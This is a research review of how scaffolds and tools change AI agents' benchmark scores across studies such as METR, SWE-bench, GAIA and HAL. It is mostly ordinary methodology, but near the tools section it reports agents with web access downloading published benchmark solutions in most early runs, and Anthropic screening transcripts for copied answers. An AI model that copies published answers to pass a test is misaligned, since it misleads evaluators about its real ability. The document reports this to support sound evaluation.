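The test set had 195 tasks in 12 families. Four families were questions and puzzles: 49 tasks from GAIA, 50 hard science questions, 38 estimation problems, and 14 tasks in which the agent had to find the best input to an unknown function. The other eight involved practical work such as repairing servers, copying a simple web game or training an image classifier. METR ran each task in the small families three times to give those families more weight, but questions and puzzles still made up about 61% of the score. METR had not used any of the tasks to develop its agents.

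It built four scaffolds, which roughly followed its own progress over the previous year:

- Basic: a short prompt, a command line and Python.
- Chat: the same idea, but using OpenAI's own format for messages and tool requests.
- All tools: added web browsing, file editing, image viewing and aids to structured reasoning.
- All tools plus a reward model: the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a fine-tuned copy of it chose one. METR had trained this copy on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

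Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, which METR intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution would need. Success rates had levelled off by that point, so a higher limit would probably have raised them only slightly.

| Model | Scaffold | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 before post-training | Basic | 5% (± 2) |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | Basic | 30% (± 6) |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | All tools plus a reward model | 38% (± 6) |

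OpenAI's post-training, which turns a model that only continues text into one that follows instructions, raised the score from 5% to 30%. This gain was about as large as the one from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the most advanced scaffold. METR's own work on scaffolds added another 8 points, which was not statistically significant. If the two error ranges are independent, the true gain from that work could be from about zero to 16 points.

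A rough conversion puts this result on the same scale as the earlier estimates. Davidson and colleagues thought that GPT-4 had used about ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5. If a tenfold increase adds about 26 points on METR's tasks, then 8 points corresponds to a factor of 2, well below the usual range of 5 to 20. This is probably partly because METR's scaffolds started from a model that OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions. Many of the earlier comparisons used models with little or no post-training, which left more for a prompt or scaffold to fix.

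METR also tried two popular open-source agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct built with the software library LangChain. Both did noticeably worse than the basic scaffold with the same model, even though METR had added its own code to the LangChain agent to handle long outputs and stalled commands. Testing GPT-4 only in AutoGPT would have underestimated it, and switching to a simpler scaffold could have fixed much of the problem.

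METR left out some more advanced agents, including LATS, because their designers assumed that an agent could submit several answers and receive feedback on each. METR's tasks offered no such feedback, and the large gains published for these agents may not carry over to tasks without it.

METR gave two reasons why its estimates might be too high. First, it picked tasks that it expected to be at the right difficulty for its agents, and it included some task families only after an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo had succeeded at least once. Small improvements raise scores most on tasks of middling difficulty, since agents already solve the easy ones and keep failing the hardest. Second, METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the version of GPT-4 without post-training. With more work on them, that version would probably have scored above 5%, which would shrink the first step.

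Dropping task families on which the GPT-4 Turbo agent scored zero could also have hidden gains from better scaffolds, as in the invented example of 1,000 jobs.

METR itself thought the estimates might be too low. It could fine-tune the models only through OpenAI's public service, which allowed a limited kind of training, and it hadn't tried some obvious techniques, such as fine-tuning the agent on examples of people doing tasks. Its tasks also didn't specifically test dangerous abilities, which might improve more because OpenAI had probably done less to bring them out. METR concluded that dramatic gains seemed hard to get from a model with competent post-training, but it still expected "substantial headroom to remain".

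### The same model at 33% and 62%

Much larger differences appeared on SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software issues. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran 17 models in a plain scaffold with a command line, Python and a file editor, allowing up to 50 messages and two million tokens per task. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks. The best public scaffold known to use Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 62.2%.

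This 29-point gap is larger than the difference between two generations of models in the same plain scaffold. Claude 3 Opus, released eight months before that version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 14.8%, which is 18 points lower. These results fit Epoch AI's view that scores on this benchmark depend as much on the scaffold as on the model's raw capabilities.

Some of the 29 points came from tailoring the scaffolds to the benchmark. Pimpale and colleagues note that the leading scaffolds often use more computing power per task and build in knowledge of the benchmark, for example with separate prompts for finding the bug, writing a test and trying again. Those prompts might not help much with other kinds of programming.

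Other results for the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fall in between. The HAL team's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard at Princeton University lists it at 38%. Anthropic reported 49% with only a command line and a file editor, but it had put a lot of work into preventing mistakes with these tools. For instance, the editor accepted only full file paths because models got confused after moving to another folder.

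Anthropic's agent could also keep working until it stopped on its own or filled its 200,000-token context window. Many of its successful runs took hundreds of turns. The 50-message limit must have cut off some attempts that long, so part of the difference between 33% and 49% probably comes from the limit.

GPT-4o's score also varied with the scaffold. Its August 2024 version scored 20.6% in the plain scaffold and 29.8% on the Princeton leaderboard. OpenAI reported 33.2% for GPT-4o in Agentless, the best open-source scaffold at the time, though possibly with a different version.

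METR found a gain of 8 points, while Pimpale and colleagues found 29, because METR had one team building general-purpose agents and testing them on unfamiliar tasks. The 62.2% was the best of many groups' attempts at a public benchmark that they could study and tune for. Pimpale and colleagues' separate forecasts for low and high elicitation show the effect of this attention. For January 2026, they forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified of 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high, a gap of 33 points. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the forecasts were 55% and 66%, a gap of only 11 points, probably because far fewer people had tried to raise scores on it.

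### From scaffold to model

Over the same period, developers began training models in the abilities that scaffolds had supplied. In 2022, users had to prompt a model to reason step by step, but OpenAI trained o1, released in 2024, to reason at length without being asked. In the plain scaffold that Pimpale and colleagues used, o1 solved 34.2% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 20.6% for GPT-4o. Developers also trained models to use command lines and file editors over many steps, which reduced the need for elaborate scaffolds.

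By July 2025, the SWE-bench team had announced that mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of just 100 lines, scored 65% with a newer model. That beat both the 62.2% of the best elaborate scaffold of 2024 and the low-elicitation forecast for January 2026. Newer models were better in other ways too, so this result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from training in the old scaffolds' methods. But testers no longer needed those scaffolds to get such a score. SWE-bench now uses mini-SWE-agent, with only a command line, whenever it compares models directly.

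The high-elicitation forecast was too optimistic. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that the best score had risen from 74.9% to only 80.9% in six months, short of the predicted 87%. Faulty tests that reject correct solutions may explain some of the shortfall. The gap between simple and elaborate scaffolds also seems to have narrowed. If the simple agent still scored at least 65%, it was at most 16 points behind the best system, compared with the 33 points that the forecasts implied.

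The next round of scaffolds started from these gains, and testers could still fall behind. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores rose significantly when the organization upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026.

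## How much do scaffolds and tools change the score of a current model?

The 29-point gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet came from an uneven comparison. In 2026, several researchers ran cleaner experiments that kept the model and tasks the same and changed only the scaffold. They found differences ranging from about one point to 28 points.

### A 28-point difference on GAIA

Starace tested five models in three scaffolds on 139 GAIA questions, 53 from the easiest level and 86 from the middle one. Each combination had three attempts per question, and 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs finished. Starace had preregistered the study, which means publishing the predictions and the analysis plan before collecting any data. The scaffolds were:

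- ReAct: the simple loop that METR also uses.
- Planner-Actor-Rater: one role splits up the task, another does the work with tools, and a third checks progress and can ask for changes.
- Planner-then-Executor: the model writes a plan without using tools, then starts afresh with the plan in its prompt and carries it out.

On the middle level, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with Planner-Actor-Rater, but the 84% excludes runs that ended because of a fault in the connection to Anthropic's models. The fault mostly affected the two more elaborate scaffolds. The table shows how many percentage points separate each model's best and worst scaffolds on this level.

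| Model | Broken runs counted as failures | Broken runs left out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 6 |

Counting a broken run as a wrong answer lowers the scaffold's score because of a bug that wasn't in the scaffold. Leaving out broken runs assumes they would have gone as well as the others, but they may have involved harder questions, since the fault occurred when a model fetched web pages. The true gap for Opus is probably between 14 and 28 points.

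Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. This held for the Anthropic models on the easiest level, where the gaps, excluding the broken runs, were 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. Opus already scored 83% there in ReAct, so it had little room to improve. On the middle level Opus had the largest gap, and Starace rejected the prediction.

It is hard to attribute the whole 28-point gap to how the scaffolds organised the work, because their tools also differed. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two scaffolds both had a search tool and a text editor. In Starace's statistical model, those two beat ReAct by nearly the same amount for Opus, so the difference in tools could explain much of the gap.

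Starace also switched off the models' built-in reasoning to save money, although the original plan was to leave it on. A scaffold that makes a model plan ahead may partly replace this reasoning. If so, the gap would be smaller with reasoning on.

### Three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, many of which had graded correct solutions as wrong. They then ran three open-weight models, which anyone can download, on the remaining 642 tasks using three scaffolds. The mini-SWE-agent scaffold provides only a command line, while Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files. Each model attempted every task once with each scaffold, for a total of 5,778 runs.

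| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The scaffold hardly mattered for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, but Inkling scored 7.5 points lower in Pi than in OpenCode. Dan and colleagues also calculated that the task explained 31.7% of the variance in results, the model 2.65% and the scaffold 0.29%. Most of the rest was variation between individual runs.

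A share of 0.3% sounds like nothing, but it doesn't mean that the scaffold changes scores by 0.3%. Each run counts as 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. If a proportion p of the runs succeed, the variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when half succeed. A factor that explains a share v of the variance then produces differences with a standard deviation of

√(v × p(1 − p))

With half of all runs succeeding, this gives:

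- Scaffold: √(0.003 × 0.25) ≈ 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points
- Model: √(0.027 × 0.25) ≈ 0.082, or about 8 percentage points

Shares of variance look small because they depend on the squares of the differences. If two scaffolds scored 36% and 64% with the same model, the 28-point gap would matter a lot to anyone choosing between them, yet the scaffold would explain only about 8% of the variance.

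The actual differences on SWE-Bench Pro V2 were about 1.3 points for the scaffold and 3.9 for the model, smaller than 2.7 and 8. This is because about 94% of the runs succeeded, so the variance was only about 0.057. The average scores were 94.3% in mini-SWE-agent, 92.2% in Pi and 95.2% in OpenCode, which is consistent with these differences.

When nearly every run succeeds, the scaffold can make little difference to the score. Dan and colleagues also report results for 51 especially hard tasks from the same set. Inkling solved 21 of these in Pi and 32 in OpenCode, a difference of 22 percentage points. The sample is small, and they chose the tasks partly because models had failed them, but the result suggests that the 0.3% figure would not hold on a harder benchmark.

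### How much of the difference is chance?

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, on 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. They ran each model in three open-source scaffolds: Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands. Qwen scored 48% in Goose and 50% in each of the other two. MiniMax scored 38% in Goose and 46% in each of the other two.

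With 50 tasks, a difference of 8 points is four tasks, and the 95% confidence interval ran from zero to 18 points. The paper's results are also inconsistent. Its breakdown of failures lists 17, 22 and 21 solved tasks for MiniMax, which would make the largest difference 10 points.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) includes an even smaller comparison in an appendix, testing the four scaffolds that come with τ-bench on 15 of its customer-service tasks. The same model's score changed by up to 27 points, or four tasks, depending on the scaffold. But when the team reran one combination of model and scaffold without changing anything, the number of solved tasks rose from 11 to 13. If a model had a 75% chance of passing each task, the best and worst scores from four equally good scaffolds would differ by about 23 points on average. Real scores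 vary less from run to run, because a model nearly always passes some tasks and nearly always fails others. Even so, 15 tasks are too few to show much about which scaffold is better.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested whether changing the scaffold does more than running the same one again. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and repeated many of the runs. They then counted the tasks that one run solved and the other did not:

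| What changed between the two runs | Tasks with a different result (median) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13% |
| The scaffold | 13% |
| The model | 26% |

Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks would detect a true 13-point difference only about half the time, so they also ran four of the models on 447 easier tasks from the same benchmark. Averaged over these models, scores with Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points. Eight of the twelve comparisons between two scaffolds running the same model were precise enough to rule out a difference of more than 5 points.

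Some differences were too large to be chance. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode solved 8 to 9 points fewer of the easier tasks than the other two scaffolds. When a response reached the maximum length, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. Thirty-four of OpenCode's runs ended this way, and all but one failed. A tester who used only OpenCode would have underestimated the model because of a small flaw in the scaffold.

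With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, OpenCode solved 27 of the 45 hardest tasks in each of its two runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and 20. On the easier tasks, the two scaffolds were less than 2 points apart with this model. The best scaffold for one model or set of tasks may therefore be a poor choice for another.

### What does the scaffold do to the cost?

Scaffolds that solve about the same number of tasks can use very different amounts of computing power. In tests by Dan and colleagues, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with Pi and 2.6 million with mini-SWE-agent. Liu and Han found that GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much to run in the most expensive scaffold as in the cheapest. For Claude Opus 5.5, the difference was only 8%.

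Vats and Golev report a much larger difference. Qwen used about 28,000 tokens per solved task in Goose and 1.15 million in OpenCode, 40 times as many. That ratio is probably far too high. The Goose figure works out to roughly 750 tokens per turn, although scaffolds normally resend the whole history each turn. Liu and Han measured about 800 tokens for the instructions and tool descriptions alone, even in mini-SWE-agent. Goose's counter probably left out most of the repeated text, while OpenCode's included it. Vats and Golev list differences in token accounting as a possible cause.

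### Do the companies' own products do better?

If careful engineering raised scores a lot, Claude Code and Codex should beat simple research scaffolds. METR tested this in February 2026 by measuring time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, such as 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs for the task.

METR compared Claude Code with ReAct for Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe for GPT-5. Preliminary measurements suggested that, of METR's two usual scaffolds, ReAct was better for Opus 4.5 and Triframe was better for GPT-5. To see how much the results depended on the particular tasks, METR recalculated them for many random resamples of the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so Triframe may have been better for GPT-5, although the difference was not statistically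 significant.

Codex and Claude Code may have been at a disadvantage in METR's tests because they are mainly for people who check on the agent as it works, and nobody was there to reply. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do more if the user wanted. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes followed its plan to the end and submitted a poor solution without trying another approach. METR thought that small changes, such as telling the agents not to give up early, might improve the results moderately.

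METR also checked whether Claude Code had run out of tokens. Raising the limit from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the preliminary estimate. METR did not test GPT-5-Codex, the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI made for Codex, which might have done better in Codex. Both models it tested are now about a year old, so the result may not apply to current ones.

Later studies also found no consistent advantage for a company's own scaffold. *Harness or Model?* (2026) compared company scaffolds with a neutral one on 80 private programming tasks and found no clear difference in success rates. Its confidence intervals were 11 and 17 points wide, so it could easily have missed a difference of several points. The neutral scaffold cost 1.2 to 1.6 times as much per solved task. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) tested 66 combinations of model and scaffold on three benchmarks. Claude did best in Claude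 Code on two of them and in OpenHands on the third, while GPT never got its highest score in Codex.

### Results for the newest models

The largest experiment with current models is *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant or checking a bill, based on more than 10 million requests to personal assistants. *ShellBench* tested 19 models in five scaffolds, with three attempts at each of three settings for how hard the model works, for a total of 84,600 attempts, mostly in November 2026. For a typical model, the best and worst scaffolds differed by 8.3 points, much less than the 47.9 points between the best and worst models in a typical scaffold.

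Among the five models with the highest average scores, the scaffold mattered about as much as the model. The typical difference was 9.6 points between scaffolds and 7.9 between models. The difference between models was smaller here partly because all five were chosen for their high scores.

| Model | Worst scaffold | Average of five | Best scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.4% (Claude Code) | 62.5% | 65.3% (Pi) |
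| Claude Fable 5.2 | 60.0% (Codex, OpenClaw) | 61.9% | 65.3% (Hermes) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 53.2% (Claude Code) | 61.4% | 64.7% (Hermes) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 56.6% (Claude Code) | 58.8% | 60.6% (Pi, Hermes) |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54.1% (Claude Code) | 58.7% | 63.7% (Codex) |

These figures fit Starace's finding that strong models do not always depend less on the scaffold. The difference between the best and worst scaffolds exaggerates how far a typical score falls below the best. A tester who picked one of the five scaffolds at random would have scored these models an average of 2 to 5 points below their best results, and up to about 2 of those points could be due to chance. But testing GPT-6.1 Sol only in Claude Code would have put it 11.5 points below its best result.

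Claude Code was the worst scaffold for all four models from companies other than Anthropic, perhaps because Anthropic fitted it too closely to its own models. But Fable 5.2 did slightly better in Hermes than in Claude Code, and none of the three OpenAI models did best in Codex.

The grading may have affected these differences. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the models being tested, graded 90 of the 100 tasks, and it agreed with human graders on about 90% of criteria. An agent also had to meet every criterion to pass. In one task, 828 of 846 attempts chose the right restaurant but only 220 passed, mostly because the others had not named all the files they should have relied on. A scaffold that reminds a model to list its sources could therefore raise its ShellBench score without helping it choose the right restaurant more often.

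### Why do the experiments disagree?

The gap between the best and worst scaffold depends largely on how bad the worst one is. Liu and Han describe an experiment in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% once the researchers had connected it properly. Including the 19.1% in a comparison would greatly exaggerate how much scaffolds matter, because competent testers would notice and fix such a problem. METR's plain scaffolds already worked well, so Claude Code and Codex had less to improve on.

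Scores also depend on how much of the work the scaffold leaves to the model. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues studied a benchmark in which agents had to collect trade records from an unreliable data service. Its original scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results by itself. Claude and Kimi both averaged 97.5 out of 100, but a simple program without any language model scored 96.8. The researchers then made the models do this work themselves and graded the records for accuracy. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores of eight models ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for two older open-weight models. The original scaffold had been doing work that the weak models could not do well themselves. ReAct, Claude Code and Codex all leave most decisions to the model, so switching between them is a much smaller change than the one in this study.

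A scaffold can also leave out information that the model needs. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared asking six models directly with using three scaffolds, and analysed 60,112 of the 62,808 responses collected. The tests measured safety rather than ability, covering bias, truthfulness, agreeing with the user's opinions, and refusing harmful requests but not harmless ones. Two of the scaffolds, ReAct and one in which a second copy of the model criticised the answer, each changed the average score by less than one point.

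The remaining scaffold, map-reduce, lowered the score by 7.3 points on average. It split each question into parts for separate copies of the model, and these copies usually did not see the multiple-choice options. The effect varied widely between models. On the test of whether a model agrees with the user, map-reduce lowered the safety score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8 points.

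The type of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variance in Gringras's study, close to the 0.3% on SWE-Bench Pro V2. But three of the study's four safety benchmarks were multiple-choice, and the models used a tool in only about a quarter of the ReAct runs. A scaffold has far fewer chances to help or hurt on a multiple-choice question than on a task with hundreds of steps, so we can't conclude from this result how much scaffolds matter for agents.

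The effect of the scaffold also depends on the kind of work. On a set of research tasks, *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) found differences of 2 to 3 points between scaffolds and 15 to 24 between models. In *GameLogicBench* (2026), where agents program the rules of video games, Qwen-3.8-Max solved 26% of the tasks in its worst scaffold and 44% in its best. *When Agents Fail* (2026) ran models four times on each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2 and compared four scaffolds. The average score varied between scaffolds by 8 points for a DeepSeek model and 13 for Kimi-K2.7. One possible reason for the smaller effects on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro is that developers have trained their models heavily on repairing code, but it can't be the only one, because Inkling and Qwen3.8-27B were still sensitive to the scaffold there.

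People tend to quote the largest difference in a study. Starace's 28-point difference was the largest of ten, one for each model on each level. When broken runs are counted as failures, the median difference on the middle level is 14 points.

### Does the scaffold change which model looks best?

A scaffold that added five points to every model's score would leave the ranking unchanged. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, looked for small sets of tasks that could stand in for whole benchmarks. The data covered eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, according to Starace. When agents used a new scaffold, the small sets still ranked them in roughly the right order but were worse at predicting their actual scores. Ndzomga suggests that most scaffolds suit all models about equally well, so the few built for one family of models have little effect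 on the overall order.

Rankings are less stable for models of similar ability. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Claude beat GPT on Terminal-Bench in OpenHands but lost to it in three other scaffolds, by as much as 30 points in Pi. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly models ranked across scaffolds, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on one benchmark and 0.15 on another, though with wide margins of error. One randomly chosen scaffold is usually enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but not to decide which of the top three is best.

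Knowing the model helps far more than knowing the scaffold when predicting a score. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) used results from the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard to predict the score of a known model in a known scaffold. Predictions based only on the same model's other scores were wrong by 4.9 points on average, and accounting for the scaffold reduced the error to 4.1.

### Scores with and without tools

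Most of these experiments compared scaffolds that could all run commands, and a capable model can use commands to do much of what other tools offer. Liu and Han removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code in one test and the command line in another. In both tests, Claude Opus 5 scored within one task of its usual 35 or 36 out of 45, and it could still edit files with whichever of the two remained. An extra tool should matter more when it lets a model do something that was previously impossible or very difficult.

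Humanity's Last Exam allows a more direct test, because a model can answer its 2,500 questions with or without tools. Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% when it could search the web, fetch web pages and run code, according to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web page summarising Anthropic's results for the model. The gain of 7.9 points equals about 200 more correct answers, or 18% of the questions the model failed without tools.

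The tools may not account for the whole gain. The version with tools could also use up to 3 million tokens per question, with the scaffold condensing the history every 50,000 tokens, so the model may have been able to work much longer on each question. On the other hand, a search tool would probably help more with ordinary factual questions than with this exam, whose designers tried to exclude questions that a quick web search could answer.

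Web access can also raise a score by letting a model find the answers. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam, used a second model to check the transcripts for answers copied from such sources, and counted confirmed cases as wrong. Liu and Han had to discard their early runs with web access because the agent had downloaded the published solution in 71% of those with DeepSeek and Qwen models. They ran all their final tests offline.

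The gain from tools can be much larger when the task involves files that are hard for a model to read directly. GDP.pdf consists of 100 requests about real PDF documents. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Claude Fable 5 passed 29.8% of them under strict grading, and gives scores of 72.7% with an internal scaffold and 87.6% with Python tools. The two higher figures may come from more lenient grading, so the true gain could be smaller than 58 points. But a model that can run Python can extract a document's text, search it and add up the figures in a table, instead of relying on what it sees on the page.

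## What do leaderboards show when one model is run in several scaffolds?

Each controlled experiment tested only a few models. Public leaderboards cover many more combinations of model and scaffold and include some of the largest recorded score differences between scaffolds, but other conditions often changed along with the scaffold.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

A team based at Princeton University runs the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) to make agent scores easier to compare. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) covers nine models and nine benchmarks. The team looked for earlier results and found only two benchmarks on which anyone had tested four or more of these models in the same scaffold. They then ran the nine models themselves, making 21,730 attempts at a cost of about $40,000.

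| Benchmark | What the agent does | Specialised scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Answers questions that need web research | Open Deep Research |
| AssistantBench | Runs errands on the web | Browser-Use |
| Online Mind2Web | Operates live websites | Browser-Use, SeeAct |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixes 50 of the 500 software issues | SWE-Agent |
| USACO | Solves competitive programming problems | USACO Episodic + Semantic |
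| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproduces the results of scientific papers | CORE-Agent |
| ScienceAgentBench | Analyses and plots data | Self-Debug |
| SciCode | Programs scientific algorithms | SciCode Tool Calling |
| τ-bench Airline | Helps airline customers | None (the team dropped one that contained test questions) |

The specialised scaffolds have some knowledge of their tasks built in. For example, CORE-Agent's prompts explain how to reproduce a paper. HAL also has a generalist scaffold, which uses the same tools and prompts for every benchmark. In this scaffold, the model takes each action by writing Python code. The team first tried it on three benchmarks, then on most of the others.

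The generalist scaffold lost to CORE-Agent in 9 of 12 comparisons and to SWE-Agent in 11 of 12. It was cheaper in 20 of these 24 comparisons, so part of the specialised scaffolds' lead may come from using more computing power.

Some low scores came from faults in the setup. Agents on AssistantBench got conflicting instructions. The benchmark's instructions were to return a blank if they couldn't find the answer, but the scaffold's were to return something and flag it as unsuccessful. Some models therefore submitted an explanation of why they had no answer, which lowered their scores. In about 40% of failed tasks on three of the benchmarks, agents ran into an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file.

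### A hundredfold difference in cost

In *Just a Wrapper?* (2026), Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reanalysed HAL's results for 18 models. In the most extreme cases, a specialised scaffold matched the generalist one's accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so in those cases changing the scaffold could cut the price as much as two years of progress would.

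The hundredfold saving comes from comparing the best accuracy that any model achieved at a given cost in each scaffold, so the cheaper run may use a different model. HAL's results page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, shows much smaller cost differences for individual models, the largest being about sixfold for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the hundredfold saving probably came from a good scaffold letting a cheap model match an expensive one in a poor scaffold. HAL's costs also ignore discounts for text a model has already processed, which matter most for scaffolds that resend long histories.

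The effect of a specialised scaffold varied with the benchmark. On ScienceAgentBench, it made every model more accurate and cheaper to run. On GAIA, it helped some models and hurt others. Two GAIA models picked at random had only about a 58% chance of ranking in the same order in both scaffolds.

### Do scaffolds explain more than models?

Gundlach and colleagues also report that scaffolds explain more of the variation in HAL's results than models do. They reached this conclusion with a regression, a method for predicting one quantity from several others:

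1. They converted each score p to log(p / (1 − p)), which gives more weight to improvements near 0% or 100%. On this scale, going from 94% to 95% counts almost five times as much as going from 50% to 51%.
2. They predicted the converted scores from the benchmark and the logarithm of the cost. This baseline had an adjusted R² of 0.519, meaning that it explained about 52% of the variation after a correction for the number of variables.
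3. They added a variable for each model and recorded how much the adjusted R² rose.
4. They went back to the baseline and added a variable for each scaffold instead. The adjusted R² rose by more than it had with the models.

The regression adds variables in steps because most scaffolds appear on only one benchmark. Adding all the variables at once could have attributed an easy benchmark's high scores to the scaffold used on it. Starting from a baseline that already includes the benchmark prevents this.

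The regression doesn't treat models and scaffolds equally, though. A scaffold that appears on only one benchmark has a variable that can fit that benchmark exactly, while a model has a single variable for all of them. If a model is good at programming and bad at browsing, its variable can only capture the average. The baseline also reduces how much of the score is attributed to models, because expensive models tend to score higher and the regression has already attributed part of that to cost. The result therefore describes accuracy for a given cost, rather than accuracy alone.

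Models were also not assigned to scaffolds at random. Claude Code ran only with Claude models, so its high scores may partly reflect how good those models are at the task. Gundlach and colleagues warn that specialised scaffolds may be overfitted to their benchmarks, in which case they would help less with new tasks of the same kind. They also point out that every effect is relative to HAL's generalist scaffold. Many of the other scaffolds would have looked far better compared with one without tools.

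*Agent Evaluation Reliability*, a later analysis of HAL's data from October 2026, found about even odds that performance varies more between models than between scaffolds overall, so it did not show that scaffolds matter more. It used the results of 29,923 individual attempts and did not adjust for cost.

### Do different scaffolds rank models in the same order?

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* calculates how far two scaffolds agree on the ranking of models as

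agreement = C / (C + D)

where C is the variance between models that shows up in both scaffolds, and D is the variance that comes from chance and from some models suiting one scaffold better than the other.

CORE-Bench Hard had the highest agreement, 0.852, with a 95% interval from 0.631 to 0.947. Online Mind2Web had the lowest, 0.151, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.577. The intervals are wide because HAL has only two or three scaffolds per benchmark, but these two don't overlap. Online Mind2Web's low agreement is consistent with Kapoor and colleagues' earlier observation that Claude models did better in Browser-Use, which controls the browser through software commands, while OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct, which works from screenshots.

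Adding tasks would barely make the model ranking more reliable. Online Mind2Web already has 300, and the study estimates that an unlimited number would raise the ranking's reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. More tasks average out luck on individual tasks, but models that suit the scaffold have the same advantage on each new task. Testers would have to add scaffolds instead. Rankings of complete systems, meaning a particular model in a particular scaffold, were much more reliable, at 0.935 to 0.994.

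The study also found that changing the scaffold can change which tasks get solved without raising the total. It estimated an 84% probability that, once overall differences are set aside, success on individual tasks depends more on the scaffold than on the model. A model with the same score in two scaffolds may therefore be able to solve many more tasks than it solves in either one. Liu and Han, by contrast, found that switching scaffolds changed no more results than rerunning the same one, perhaps because their three coding scaffolds were more alike than HAL's.

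### Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-Bench Pro

To show how much scaffolds matter, Zhang and colleagues cite two scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-Bench Pro: 45.9% in the benchmark's standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. They took both from a page by Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents. Quesma (2026) lists the 55.4% score as self-reported.

Other testers found smaller differences. Joobandi's *Auggie tops SWE-Bench Pro* (2026) reports running the model in three coding products, including Auggie, a product of Joobandi's employer, Augment Code. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports a result in Terminus-2, a scaffold with only a command line.

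| Scaffold for Claude Opus 4.5 | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Agent | 45.9% | Deng and colleagues |
| Claude Code | 49.8% | Joobandi |
| Cursor | 50.2% | Joobandi |
| Terminus-2 | 51.4% | CAIS |
| Auggie | 51.8% | Joobandi |
| Claude Code | 55.4% | Zhang and colleagues |

Anthropic reported 51.6%. The 55.4% is the outlier, more than 5 points above Joobandi's result for the same model in the same product. Without it, the other scaffolds scored 4 to 6 points higher than SWE-Agent, whose margin of error was 3.6 points. The bare command line did as well as the commercial products, so SWE-Agent may have suited this model badly. Joobandi credits Auggie's lead to its better code search, but a lead of 2 points or less from a single run could easily be chance.

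### Larger differences on SWE-bench Verified

Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The differences are larger on HAL's 50-task version, where Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-Agent and 34% in the generalist scaffold, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. Each gap is 17 tasks, which is too large to be due to chance.

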